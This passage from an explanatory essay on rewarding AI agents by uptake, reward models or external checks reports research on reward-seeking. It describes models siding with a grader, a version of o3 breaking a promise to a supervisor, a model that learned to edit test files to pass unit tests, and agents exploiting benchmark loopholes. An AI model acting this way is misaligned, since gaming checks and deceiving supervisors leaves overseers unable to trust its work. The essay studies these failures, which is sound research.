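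Even then, the runs might provide little to learn from. If each of eight versions independently had a 94.7% chance of being used, the rate for GitSwarm's programming contributions, all eight would be used about 65% of the time. In those cases, a reward of 1 for any use would be identical for every version, and comparing them would provide no training signal. Counting uses would separate the versions better, but would also favor whatever is easiest to cite. An agent could earn more reward by publishing a convenient summary or a slightly modified baseline than by solving a hard problem that few others can build on.

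### Learning to please the reader

An agent trained on uptake may learn to predict what later agents choose, whether or not the choice is sound. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar effect in OpenAI's o3. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because, whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as a model whose goal is to help its users.

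The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and trained the second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They measured reward-seeking by comparing how often the copies used each style:

gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B)

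They repeated this with versions of o3 from four stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against company leadership, so they had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

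This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The increase was less consistent in two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues did not study archives, where a changing group of later agents would act as the grader.

An agent can please readers that run its code only if the code works, but it may be able to please readers that choose from summaries with confident prose alone. If it runs on the same model as its readers, it could use its own preferences to predict theirs. To test whether agents tailor their reports in this way, developers could adapt the method by giving two copies of an agent opposite beliefs about what later agents like and checking whether the copies report the same experiment differently.

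Uptake may be safer as a way to audit a reward model than as a training signal. If agents increasingly abandon artifacts that score highly, the reward model may have become a worse guide to quality. This audit would work only while authors have little reason to inflate the uptake of their own artifacts.

### External checks can fail too

Rewarding only uses that lead to a passed external check would reduce the reward for fluent but useless work, but it would also give agents a reason to exploit the check. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of agent tasks and found that such exploitation generally increased across successive model releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The rates also depend on how many loopholes each task has, so they don't measure a model's general tendency to cheat.

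Learning to exploit checks may also encourage models to seek reward more broadly. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass unit tests by editing the test files. On simple Python tasks, its average gap in favor of the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap rose less for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

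Checks can also reject correct work. Experts who audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the corrected problems in each set within four attempts, so the published scores had substantially understated what models could do.

| Signal | What it measures | How it fails |
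|---|---|---|
| Uptake | Whether later agents cite or build on an artifact | It arrives late, misses work that nobody sees, and can follow fluency or popularity instead of correctness |
| Reward model | Which output the people or models behind its training data would probably prefer | It can favor confidence, length or familiar style, and becomes less reliable as agents optimize for its score |
| External check | Whether an artifact passes a particular test | It covers only what the test measures, may contain errors, and gives agents a reason to exploit loopholes |
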